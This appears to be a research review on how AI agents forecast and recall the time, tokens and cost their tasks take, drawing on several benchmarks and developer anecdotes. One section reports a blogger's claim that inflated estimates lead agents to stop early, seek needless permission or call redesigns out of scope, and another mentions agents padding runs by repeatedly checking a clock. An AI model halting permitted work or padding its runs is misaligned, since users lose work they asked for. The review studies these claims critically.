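Agents can also forecast how many tokens or how much money they will need, and here the errors seem to go the other way. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They recorded every turn as each model worked through a task, then replayed the record up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a lower and an upper bound or answer "impossible". They asked in a replay because forecasting during the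 task would itself use up tokens.

Three of the four environments (box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching for information, and software repairs) measured tokens. The fourth was a simulated warehouse business, where the model forecast its costs, its use of storage space and the number of weeks it needed. Each turn advances the simulation by two weeks, however long the model takes to reply, so none of the forecasts concerned wall-clock time.

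In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. Gemini and Qwen underestimated the most, and Opus and Sonnet were the most accurate. The forecast intervals often missed the true value. Gemini did best in the warehouse environment, where 50.2% of its intervals contained the true value, while none of Qwen's did on the search questions. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

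Training improved the forecasts but didn't make them reliable. When Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the box-pushing puzzles, the share of its intervals that contained the true value rose from 10.5% to 47%. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score, so most of what they had learned applied to a single type of task.

People commonly underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Models made similar underestimates in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that models overestimate when they forecast in minutes. Lin and colleagues' prompts may account for some of the difference. Their token prompts told the model at each turn how much it had used and stated a limit, for example 2,500 tokens for a puzzle. A model that predicts it can finish has to give a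 figure below the limit, which restricts how far it can overestimate. The timing of the question does not explain the difference, because the models also underestimated at the start of the task in a pilot on the puzzles and the search questions.

Both results can be true of the same agent. A forecast in minutes depends on how many tokens the agent expects to use and how fast it thinks it generates them. Suppose an agent needs 6,000 tokens for a job and generates 50 a second, so the job takes two minutes. If it expects to need 4,000 tokens but thinks it generates only 10 a second, it will forecast almost seven minutes. It has underestimated the tokens by a third and still overestimated the time more than threefold. Neither study asked agents to forecast both tokens and minutes for the same job, so we can't tell whether the long forecasts occur because agents underestimate their own speed.

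## Whether forecasts copy human working time

Coding agents overestimate the most when they write plans that assign days or weeks to each stage. These estimates look like a person's, and developers who complain about them usually blame training text about human work. Stark's *Quick Tip* (2026) describes a coding phase that Claude Code estimated would take 6 to 8 hours and finished in about 10 minutes, which made the estimate about 36 to 48 times too long.

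Stark writes that this happens time and again, but his figures are round numbers from memory, not from a log. Another developer, Eivind Kjosbakken, reportedly got an estimate of three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took one day, which is 15 to 20 times too long, assuming five-day weeks. These anecdotes can't show how common such errors are, because people write about absurd estimates and rarely about good ones.

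In *Claude Code in a Crunch*, the blogger subaud (2026) recorded how long Claude Code subagents took to build three small programs (a URL shortener, a table parser and a rate limiter), with and without an urgent deadline. subaud repeated the whole set once. Every estimate was between 25 and 45 minutes, but the runs took between 63 seconds and 12 minutes. subaud reports that the estimates were 5 to 20 times the actual duration, but the recorded times give a range of about 2 to 29 times.

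subaud thinks the model anchors on how long a person would need. That is doubtful here, because half an hour would be quick for a person writing a rate limiter with tests and six or seven required features. The model may just have a habitual answer for small programs.

### What a plan in weeks might mean

Stark's theory is that Claude learned its estimates from programming books and accounts of software projects, which reflect human speed. If so, Claude will give a human duration even for a task it is about to do itself.

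But a plan often doesn't specify who will do the work. "Server side: one week" could be a wrong forecast for the agent or a reasonable one for a team of developers. Software plans are normally written for teams, and the user may want one to show a manager. If the plan describes a team's work, it isn't wrong just because the agent finished in eleven minutes.

According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, estimated that a human team would have needed roughly a year to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language. By his account, the developer Jared Sumner did it with agents in six days. An agent that forecast one year would have matched Cherny's estimate for a human team, but its forecast would have been about 60 times longer than the job actually took.

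Stark's case is harder to excuse this way, because Claude was proposing work it would start next. Even so, it is unclear whether "hours of coding time" meant Claude's hours or a person's.

### Asking about "you", an AI agent or a human

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed this ambiguity in their 4,100 sessions by naming the worker as "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Each session started fresh, so a model could not base its answer about itself on an earlier answer about a human.

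The forecasts varied widely with the choice of worker. Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for the human as for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the forecasts by only 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol, and replacing the skilled professional with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%. Both models also forecast slightly shorter times for themselves than for a frontier AI agent.

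The models therefore give different estimates for human and machine work, which makes the charitable reading of a four-week plan more plausible. This doesn't confirm that reading, because every version of the question named a worker. Asking only "How long will this take?" would show which estimate a model gives by default.

The gap also depended on the task. On short tasks, neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person, but on long ones the predicted advantage grew to roughly tenfold. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, both predicted that the human would do better. The models therefore seem to adjust for the kind of work instead of dividing every human time by the same number.

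An extreme case was rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua:

| Model | Forecast for itself | Forecast for a skilled human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 480 minutes | 240,000 minutes | 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 240 minutes | 250,000 minutes | about 1,040 |

The models' forecasts for a human come to about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. These may partly reflect the history of the real project, because the models occasionally named the person who had first done the work when asked about a human. When asked about themselves, they listed technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. Their forecasts for themselves, 480 and 240 minutes, match a full and a half working day, but two round numbers are only weak evidence that the models copied human working time.

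These results rule out the simplest form of imitation. The remaining explanation is that models adjust for being machines, but too little. In the clearest example, Sol's forecasts for itself were about a third of its forecasts for a human, yet on the AgentTime suite they were still about three times its actual runtime. If both ratios held for the same tasks, Sol's forecast for a human would be about nine times its own runtime, but it would have divided that forecast by only three to get its own.

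The evidence on Fable is weaker. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 about the three workers, but the full suite used Fable 5.1, whose forecasts were only 1.3 times too long on average. Fable 5.1 may have little error left to correct, at least when the question uses "you" and asks for minutes.

An earlier study of Fable 5 and Sol found that their forecasts were most accurate on long tasks and overshot more on short ones. The models also claimed to be no faster than people on short tasks, as would be expected if they started from human working time and adjusted too little. Grouping the tasks by actual runtime probably exaggerates the pattern, though, because the shortest group includes tasks that an agent happened to finish quickly, and the forecasts for those look too long.

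### How well models estimate human working time

A model can convert human time into machine time correctly only if its estimate of the human time is accurate. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had estimated and then tracked their time. The model was given only each task's title and description, while the developers had known the code and how long similar jobs had taken.

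| | Rank correlation with tracked time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten worked examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers did, but its estimates covered too narrow a range. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and overall it was more prone to overestimate. Some narrowing is sensible when a forecaster has only a title and a description, because a guess near the typical time is the safest.

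Changing how the prompt described the worker also had little effect on Claude's estimates of how long a human would need. Across 1,800 conversations, estimates from the different prompts correlated at 0.89 to 0.93.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had GPT-5 read condensed transcripts of Claude Code sessions and estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On average, GPT-5's estimates were within a factor of two to three of those METR's staff gave for 34 of the sessions, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83.

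That figure isn't directly comparable with the developers' 0.67 in Anthropic's data, although it looks better. The developers' forecasts were compared with tracked time, whereas GPT-5's were made after it had seen the finished code and were compared with other people's estimates. GPT-5 gave a longer time than the human did in most of the 34 cases. METR suggests several reasons, including that staff specialise in their work and are faster at it than a generic engineer.

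Both studies suggest that models tend to overestimate somewhat how long people take to do tasks. A model that bases its runtime forecast on such an estimate would forecast too long a runtime, even if it knew exactly how much faster it works than a person. This could explain an overestimate by a factor of about two, but not the factor of 36 in Stark's case.

### The human planning fallacy

Agents' long forecasts may be copied from human estimates even though people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias called the planning fallacy that Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross studied in 1994. An optimistic estimate for a human is still far too long for a machine. If a developer estimates six hours for a job that takes them nine, an agent that copies the estimate and finishes in ten minutes has overestimated its own time by a factor of 36.

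People and agents probably misjudge durations for different reasons. Even when people remember earlier jobs that overran, they fail to use that experience and underestimate the next one. An agent in a fresh session has no record of its earlier runs unless the harness supplies one.

### Time horizons in human hours

A widely quoted measure of AI progress also uses human working time, and it is easy to mistake for a measure of how long agents work. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. As Epoch AI explains, the length of a task is the time a person with the necessary expertise takes to do it. METR collects those times, records how often the model succeeds at each task and fits a curve. A simple version is

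$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With $k = 1$, a model that has a one-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which matches the drop METR found for its best early model.

The formula uses human time to measure a task's difficulty and does not include the agent's own runtime. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes or in two days, and METR would score the success the same way. The horizon is also specific to the tasks METR chose, which are mostly software jobs that need little outside context, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever a person does in a working day.

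The blogger with the four-week plan argues that because horizons keep doubling, the rate at which agent minutes replace human weeks must keep changing. That does not follow, because a model could become able to do harder tasks without getting faster at the ones it could already do. The rate may well be changing, but measuring it requires both agents' runtimes and people's times for the same tasks.

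### Whether long estimates make agents stop

The same blogger claims that inflated estimates change what agents do. An agent deciding whether to continue has to compare the work left with the time or budget it thinks it has, so if it overestimates the work by a factor of 40, it will stop too early. It might finish the first phase in four minutes and then ask permission to start a second phase that it estimates will take "1-2 weeks", or call a full redesign out of scope and patch the code instead. The blogger argues that the effect is greatest on the largest tasks, because agents estimate that small ones will take hours and do them anyway.

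The reasoning is plausible, but it rests on examples rather than a count of how often agents decline or split tasks. An agent may ask before a big change because its developers trained it to, or because a mistake would be hard to undo. Most of the forecasts in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study can't show which explanation is right, because the agents made them in separate sessions from the work. When GPT-5.5 made its forecast and did the task in the same turn, it went ahead, but its average forecast of 72 minutes is far shorter than two weeks, and an agent in an automated run has nobody to ask.

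Stark complains that Claude suggests breaks and declares the working day over, so it seems to imitate human working habits as well as human estimates. Before leaving on an errand, he told it to define its own blocks of work, check the server's clock after each one and continue until at least 11:10. It completed eight blocks in 39 minutes. He had also told it not to stop or ask questions, which could explain the long run even if it judged time no differently.

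Researchers could directly test how inflated estimates affect an agent's decisions by giving it the same large task several times, supplying an estimate of ten minutes in some runs and two weeks in others, and counting how often it stops to ask or does only part of the work. Until someone does this, we can only guess at the effect.

### Stating a conversion rate

The blogger's remedy is to put an exchange rate in the prompt, for example that a task a human would price at one week takes the agent about 10 minutes. With a forty-hour week, that is a rate of 240 to 1. Applying it to the cases above shows how well a single rate would have worked:

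| Case | Estimate | Time taken | Estimate divided by time taken | Estimate after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week plan (an illustration) | 3–4 weeks | 11 minutes | about 650–870 | 30–40 minutes |
| Stark's coding phase | 6–8 hours | about 10 minutes | 36–48 | 1.5–2 minutes |
| Kjosbakken's chatbot feature | 3–4 weeks | 1 day | 15–20 | 30–40 minutes |
| subaud's small programs | 25–45 minutes | 1–12 minutes | about 2–29 | 6–11 seconds |

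The conversion makes the four-week plan much more accurate, though it is still about three times too long. It makes Stark's estimate five to seven times too short and subaud's estimates at least five times too short. A lower rate would improve Stark's and subaud's estimates but make the four-week plan less accurate.

Stating a conversion rate in the prompt could also lead a model to adjust for its speed twice. Fable 5 and Sol already forecast less time for themselves than for people, so dividing that lower figure by 240 would make it far too small. The prompt would have to make the model estimate the human time first and divide that by 240.

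Garikaparthi's feedback experiment comes closest to a test. GPT-5's overestimates shrank after one correction, but that correction was a measured error from the same kind of work, not a general rate for converting human weeks. In Anthropic's study, ten worked examples barely changed the correlation between Claude's estimates and tracked time. The examples could still have corrected the overall level of the estimates, because multiplying every estimate by the same number doesn't change the correlation.

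Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave for future work whether agents would estimate better if told their generation speed. The blogger suggests asking for the number of files, tool calls or tokens instead of hours or weeks. That would remove the ambiguity about whose time a plan describes, but the token forecasts Lin and colleagues collected were usually too low. A user who needs to know when the work will be finished would also still have to convert the count into minutes.

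## Estimating elapsed time with and without a clock

After finishing a task, an agent can estimate how long it took from the transcript of what it did, without having to predict how much work is involved. The accuracy of this estimate depends largely on whether the transcript contains clock readings or only text.

### Counting text instead of time

Under the token-time hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, a language model infers how much physical time has passed from the length and order of the text. The conversion is

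$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V$$

where $T_{\text{wall}}$ is wall-clock time in seconds, $T_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens and $V$ is the number of seconds per token. Developers usually quote speed the other way up, in tokens per second. At 80 tokens a second, $V$ is 0.0125 and 4,000 tokens take 50 seconds. At 20 tokens a second, $V$ is 0.05 and the same 4,000 tokens take 200 seconds.

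Suppose a model writes the same 4,000 tokens at two different speeds, and neither transcript contains a time cue. If someone asks how long the work took, the model receives identical input in both cases, so it can't tell the two durations apart, however capable it is. At best, it can estimate the duration by counting the tokens and assuming a speed.

The size of the error depends on how much the speed could vary. If the model answers $g$ seconds, its answer is $g/50$ times the length of the 50-second fast run, and the 200-second slow run is $200/g$ times its answer. These two factors multiply to 4, so at least one is 2 or more. The safest answer is 100 seconds, which is wrong by a factor of two for both runs. In general, if the fastest possible speed is $k$ times the slowest, the model risks being wrong by a factor of at least $\sqrt{k}$. For the range of 10 to 50 tokens a second in Garikaparthi's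 hardware example, this factor is about 2.2.

A model that counts text well but doesn't know its speed should therefore be off by no more than a factor of two or three. Time spent waiting is an obvious explanation for much larger errors. If an agent writes 4,000 tokens at the faster speed and runs a test program for ten minutes, the job takes 650 seconds, but writing the text takes only 50 of them.

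Comparing two durations is easier. If a model writes two replies at the same steady speed, $V$ is the same for both, and the longer reply must have taken longer.

### Judging which reply took longer

Wang and colleagues first tested the hypothesis with this kind of comparison. They took 300 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, each with two replies of very different lengths, and asked models which reply had taken longer to generate. The replies came from strong models such as GPT-4 and Claude, so that their quality would not distract the judges. The judges were two small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two large ones with at least 70 billion, and two reasoning models.

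The researchers used six settings. In the first three, the prompt stated that one model had written both replies at constant speed. It then gave either no further help, a hint that time is proportional to the number of tokens, or the token counts. The other three settings gave start and end times for each reply. In one, the timestamps agreed with the replies' lengths. In another, the longer reply took less time according to the timestamps, and the last setting added accurate token counts to these timestamps. In these three settings, the correct answer was the one the timestamps implied, even when they conflicted with the lengths.

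| Information in the prompt | Small models | Large models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 73% | 88% | 90% |
| Hint about tokens | 77% | 89% | 94% |
| Token counts | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Timestamps that agree with length | 79% | 95% | 99% |
| Misleading timestamps | 37% | 78% | 99% |
| Misleading timestamps and token counts | 15% | 44% | 97% |

Each figure is the average accuracy of the two models in that class, and guessing would score 50%.

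Without a hint, all the models connected length with duration to some extent. Giving the small models token counts raised their accuracy from 73% to 96%, so many of the models' errors came from misjudging the lengths. The models' explanations suggest that other errors came from relying on the content of the replies, such as how difficult the topic was. Without a hint, they cited content for between a quarter and just under half of their answers, and for five of the six models, those answers were less accurate than the ones they justified by length.

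When the timestamps agree with the lengths, a model can answer correctly from length alone, so the misleading cases, where the two disagree, test whether it uses the timestamps. In these cases, the small models scored below chance, so they often went by length instead. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned the times in over 98% of its explanations, but only 48% of those answers were correct, so a model can cite a timestamp without correctly working out which interval is longer. The reasoning models followed the timestamps almost every time, even when the token counts pointed to the other answer.

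The models in Wang and colleagues' study judged written conversations, not their own runs, so the conclusion that language models can perceive the passage of time is too strong. The three settings without timestamps also can't show whether a model can accurately estimate its own speed, because $V$ cancels out of the comparison and a model that estimated an hour per token could still get every answer right.

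### Asking a model about its own work

Right after each single-reply task, Garikaparthi showed the model the task and its output again and asked how many seconds the output had taken to generate. He supplied no timestamps.

GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, which is 5.2 times the actual time. GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19, or 1.7 times the actual time. OLMo3-7B was nearly right, estimating 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but Garikaparthi considers this a coincidence because its estimates did not correlate with the actual times. He cites a correlation of −0.06, the same figure he reports for OLMo3-7B's forecasts, so it may not be a separate measurement of its retrospective estimates.

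GPT-5's error is small enough that it could have come from counting text and using a slightly wrong generation speed. GPT-4o would have had to use a speed estimate about a fifth of the real one to reach 42 seconds that way. It may instead have repeated a familiar duration regardless of the length of its output.

Garikaparthi also had models complete both tasks in a pair and then say which had taken longer. The models were not meaningfully better at this than at predicting it beforehand. This is compatible with the high scores in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because the two replies there differed greatly in length, while Garikaparthi used his 26 hard pairs.

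The estimates for the six jobs with tools were worse. He reports them as multiples of the actual time, and the table converts them into approximate durations.

| Job | GPT-5: actual | GPT-5: estimate | GPT-4o: actual | GPT-4o: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 53 s | 11 min | 8 s | 10 s |
| Debugging | 44 s | 5 min | 12 s | 30 s |
| Data analysis | 41 s | 3 min | 616 s | 30 s |
| Command-line tool | 75 s | 30 s | 615 s | 30 s |
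| Refactoring | 67 s | 31 min | 609 s | 6 s |
| Test suite | 57 s | 5 min | 611 s | 12 s |

GPT-5 took about a minute for every job, but its estimates ranged from half a minute to half an hour. GPT-4o's estimates stayed at 30 seconds or less whether the job took eight seconds or ten minutes.

The ten-minute runs may have contained long waits or failed attempts that the model could not see when it answered. The prompt template has space for the task and the output, but not a full record of the tool calls. If GPT-4o saw only a short final output, 30 seconds would be a reasonable guess, even though the runs took 20 times as long.

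### From a clock to a transcript without times

Coding agents usually have many more time cues in their sessions. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested how much agents' estimates depend on these cues, using finished runs from 23 tasks in the AgentTime suite. Ten of the tasks were graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, ten required the agent to reproduce published research results, and three were jobs in a command-line terminal.

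The researchers asked Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, "How long did it take you to complete this task?" Each agent answered in minutes, twice per run, in each of five conditions. The researchers then compared its answers with the total length of the session.

In the first condition, the agent continued from a copy of the finished session with an elapsed-time tool added, and its estimates were almost exact.

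In the second condition, the agent had only its ordinary tools and had to find out when the run had started as well as when it had ended, for example from file dates or logs. Many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. In the third condition, the agent had no tools. In the fourth, the transcript, including the model's reasoning, was replayed through the model's API.

Accuracy changed little across these three conditions. The transcript already contained enough timing information, so the agents did not need to look anything up after the run.

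The fifth condition used a scrubbed transcript, without time cues or the model's encrypted reasoning. The errors rose sharply:

| Typical deviation | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time cues in the transcript | about 1.4× | 1.07× | about 1.0× |
| Scrubbed transcript | about 2.6× | 5.38× | about 2.6× |
| Scrubbed transcript, without the science questions | 2.0× | 1.7× | 1.4× |

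The paper's text gives the deviation with time cues for Sol only. The figures for Fable and Astra come from dividing their deviations with the cues scrubbed by the reported increases of 1.9-fold and 2.5-fold.

Short science questions caused most of Sol's and Astra's error. If all answers count equally, the table implies that Sol's estimates on those questions were typically off by a factor of about 24, compared with about 6 for Astra and 4 for Fable. On the other 13 tasks, all three agents were within a factor of about two, which is the accuracy an agent could get by counting the text and guessing how fast it was produced.

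The science questions are a special case because the agents' only tool was a clock. Nearly all the work was reasoning, which the scrubbed transcript omits along with the clock readings. That may leave little more than a question and a short answer, whether the agent spent thirty seconds or twenty minutes on it. The researchers could separate the effects of losing the text and losing the times by removing only the timestamps in one test and only the reasoning in another.

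It is also not entirely clear how these runs ended. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko write in their introduction that the error arises mostly on "short questions padded to the requested time", but they say in describing the experiment that the runs had no requested duration. An agent that pads a run by repeatedly checking the clock can take twenty minutes to do a minute's work. A scrubbed transcript of such a run would suggest a much shorter time, so padding would easily explain Sol's 24-fold miss.

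The agents also differed in how readily they guessed. In the scrubbed condition, 29 of Astra's 46 first replies and 8 of Fable's contained no number, so the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Sol always gave a number immediately, and its numbers were the least accurate. A user can't tell whether a confident "12 minutes" is based on a timestamp or on nothing, so Astra's replies without a number may have been more useful here.

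These results fit the explanation that models lack a clock, since the agents reported durations well when they had clock readings and much worse without them. The lack of a clock may also explain why GPT-5 and GPT-4o estimated their own times so badly on Garikaparthi's jobs. Newer models may be better at this, but AgentTime's agents also had full transcripts with time cues, and without those cues their errors were again several-fold.

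### Transcript length as a baseline

An agent could produce a fairly good estimate without understanding time if long runs simply leave long transcripts. In a preliminary study with 200 runs in each harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared agents' after-run reports with a simple count of the visible events in the transcript. They measured how well each correlated with actual runtime, using logarithms:

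| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Number of visible events | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Agent's own report | 0.86 | 0.48 |

In both harnesses, the number of events tracked runtime slightly better than the agents' reports did. The reports have the advantage of being in minutes, whereas an event count, like a token count, needs a conversion rate to give a duration.

The correlations in the table can't show whether the reports contain anything beyond transcript length. For that, we need the correlation between report and runtime among transcripts of the same length. If $R$ is the report, $T$ the runtime and $E$ the event count, this partial correlation is

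$$r_{RT \cdot E} = \frac{r_{RT} - r_{RE}\, r_{ET}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RE}^2)(1 - r_{ET}^2)}}$$

In an early analysis, the correlation was 0.4 after controlling for transcript length, which would mean that agents use some information besides length. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do not repeat this figure in their paper, and they caution that the correlations do not show whether the reports add any information.

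The result depends heavily on $r_{RE}$, the correlation between reports and event counts, which the paper does not give. With the Claude Code figures, the remaining correlation is 0.4 if $r_{RE}$ is 0.85, about 0.2 if it is 0.90, and zero if it is about 0.945. Even a remaining correlation of 0.4 would not be evidence of an inner clock, because a timestamp in the transcript would also produce it.

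### What elapsed-time messages can repair

A harness can add a line such as "Session time: 14 minutes" at every turn, so the agent does not have to call a tool. None of these three studies tested such messages with real elapsed time. Wang and colleagues' navigation game showed the remaining time at each step, but calculated it from token counts. Answers were nearly exact with AgentTime's elapsed-time tool, which suggests that the messages would largely fix retrospective estimates.

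Timestamps would work best if they included the elapsed time. A weaker model can misjudge an interval even when it has the start and end times, as Llama-3.1-8B did, although the reasoning models rarely made this mistake. Listing the last tool call's duration separately would also reveal waits that produce no text.

A model could also estimate its own speed from regular messages that give the elapsed time. Suppose one message gives 100 seconds and the next, 4,000 tokens later, gives 150. If the model did not wait for a tool in between, it generated 80 tokens a second. It could use that speed until the next message, then recalculate in case the server had slowed down. The harness should also supply the token count, since the small models in Wang and colleagues' experiment often misjudged which text was longer.

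The messages can't help during a long stretch of generation. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model cannot take in new external input while generating, so a message has to wait until the next tool call or the end of the turn. On Fable 5.1's 75-second chemistry question, a message would have arrived as late as the model's own first clock check. The harness would have to interrupt the reasoning to deliver the time sooner.

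Forecasts would improve less, because the agent cannot work out from elapsed time how much work is left. For forecasts, Garikaparthi recommends a log of how long earlier tasks took. But he argues that adding timestamps from outside is not a full solution, and that models may need training with explicit timing signals.

Knowing the time also doesn't make an agent act on it. The agents in AgentTime could check a clock while they worked, and some still missed the requested working time by a wide margin. For jobs that have to stop at a certain moment, Garikaparthi advises setting a timeout in the surrounding system instead of relying on the model to stop.

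## Time that passes between messages

An agent's transcript gives it some idea of how long it has worked, but not of how long a user has been away. The model generates no tokens while it waits, so without timestamps a ten-second gap and a ten-day gap leave identical transcripts.

Converting tokens to seconds covers only the time the model spends generating text. The length of a whole conversation is

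$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V + \sum_i g_i$$

where each $g_i$ is a period in which the model generates nothing. Token counts carry no information about these periods. Not knowing its own speed puts a model's estimate for its own text off by about a factor of two, but gaps vary far more. If a gap could last anything from ten seconds to ten days, the longest possibility is 86,400 times the shortest. The safest guess is then 49 minutes, which is wrong by a factor of 294 at either extreme.

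Users sometimes reveal that time has passed, for example by mentioning that they have slept since the last message. Otherwise the agent needs a timestamp or a clock to detect the gap.

### Whether to look up a price again

Suppose an agent finds a hotel room that costs $120. The user returns later and asks whether the room is under $130. The agent can answer from the transcript, which is quick but risky if the price has changed, or it can check the price again.

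In a simple model, the price changes at random at an average rate $\lambda$, so the probability that it has changed during a gap $g$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda g}$. If answering from an outdated price costs $L$ and a lookup costs $c$, the agent should look again when

$$(1 - e^{-\lambda g})\,L > c, \quad \text{or} \quad g > -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(1 - \frac{c}{L}\right)$$

If the price changes once a day on average and an outdated answer is 100 times as bad as an extra lookup, the threshold for looking it up again is about 14 minutes. The agent should therefore use the price in the transcript after three minutes but look it up again after three hours. Under the same weighting, the threshold for a share price that changes every second is a hundredth of a second, so the agent should always look it up again. A fixed value, such as the radius of the Earth, never needs a second lookup.

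The agent therefore has to know how long the user was away, roughly how fast the information goes out of date, and how much a mistake matters. A timestamp helps only with the first of these.

### TicToc

Cheng and colleagues built a dataset of such decisions, TicToc, to measure temporal blindness. Information changes slowly in 29 of its 76 scenarios (such as airline baggage rules), at a moderate pace in 25 (such as hotel rates), and fast in 22 (such as stock market orders). The researchers wrote four example conversations for each scenario, and GPT-4o generated more from them. The user asks for the same information again in some conversations and retries a failed booking in others. GPT-4.1 and human checkers removed the faulty conversations, which left 1,864.

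Each conversation ends with a question from the user. The researchers made three versions that differ only in the gap before that question, and they matched the gaps to the scenario:

| How fast the information changes | Average short gap | Average medium gap | Average long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

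Students and crowd workers judged whether the agent should answer directly or call a tool, and could say that they were unsure but leaned one way. Each version got at least five judgments, scored from 0 for a direct answer to 3 for a tool call. The researchers discarded versions with an average between 0.5 and 2.5, which left 3,016 of the original 5,592. People preferred a tool call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904. (The paper swaps the two cut-offs in one passage, which contradicts its own scale and is presumably a slip.)

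The researchers then tested 18 models, with and without timestamps. They scored each model by averaging how often it called a tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people wanted that. A model that guesses at random scores 50%, as does one that always calls a tool.

Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. No model could have done very well, because the three versions of a conversation are identical without timestamps, and a model that makes the same decision for all three must get at least one wrong if people's preference changes with the gap. With timestamps, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but none scored more than 65%. That is poor, given that the researchers had already dropped the 46% of cases on which people were unsure or divided.

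When time passes between messages, a model can rely too much on old information, for example by quoting a share price from hours ago, or too little, by repeating a lookup whose result can't have changed. Without timestamps, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called a tool almost every time, while the OpenAI and Qwen models usually didn't. With timestamps, most models called tools more often whether the information was stale or fresh, although they should have called them less often when it was fresh. They became more cautious without getting much better at telling stale information from fresh.

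The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. Annotators saw all three gaps for a conversation together, which drew their attention to time, while a model saw one version at a time. The researchers also rejected surveys in which someone repeatedly wanted a tool after a short gap but not after a longer one. People who saw only one version might have agreed less with these labels too.

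### Prompting and preference training

Adding "Be aware of the time elapsed" to the system prompt, with a note that the environment may change, had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to call a tool substantially improved the performance of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but had little effect on most other models.

Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. Their loss for each pair was

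$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \delta\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi_\theta$ can move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The margin $\delta$ is the distance between the annotators' average score and 1.5, so training has the strongest effect on the cases where they agreed most.

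The researchers trained five models on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters because the researchers lacked the computing power to train larger ones. All five improved greatly. The test scenarios were new to the models and more often involved fast-changing information, so the models had not just memorised answers. But the test conversations came from the same generator as the training ones and used the same typical gaps between messages. A model could do well by learning rules that suit those gaps, such as checking information again after any gap longer than an hour, and the experiment doesn't show how well such rules would work with real users.

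### Why timestamps alone help so little

When Cheng and colleagues gave models the length of the gap between messages as well as the timestamp, most didn't improve and the few that did gained at most four percentage points, so bad arithmetic is not the main problem.

The models often seem not to take time into account. Timestamps appeared in at most 3.2% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces, and any mention of time in at most 16%. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the gaps were of similar length, so they may have used the number of turns to judge how much time had passed. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering barely helped. The smallest ones sometimes acted against their own reasoning. In a quarter of cases, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reasoned that it should answer directly and then called a tool.

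*Before You Continue* (2026) distinguishes calculating a duration from using it. In one of its examples, a patient has an 11:30 appointment for a tooth extraction under sedation, and the assistant has said that clear fluids are allowed only until two hours before arrival. At 10:05, 35 minutes after the cut-off, the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. The model Kimi K3 recommended steady sips.

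The study tested 13 models on 33 such scenarios. When the user asked directly how much time had passed or was left, the models were right 85% of the time. When the user made an ordinary request that broke the rule, the models pointed this out only 33.2% of the time. Adding the elapsed time to the system prompt raised that rate to 62.6%.

In a larger set of scenarios, Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9% of violations, and no other model caught half. GPT-4o mini caught the fewest, at 0.1%. Opus 5 also gave the most false warnings, but only in 7% of the cases where the user was within the rules, so general caution explains little of its lead. Other AI models labelled the replies, and a human checker agreed with their labels only moderately well on this larger set.

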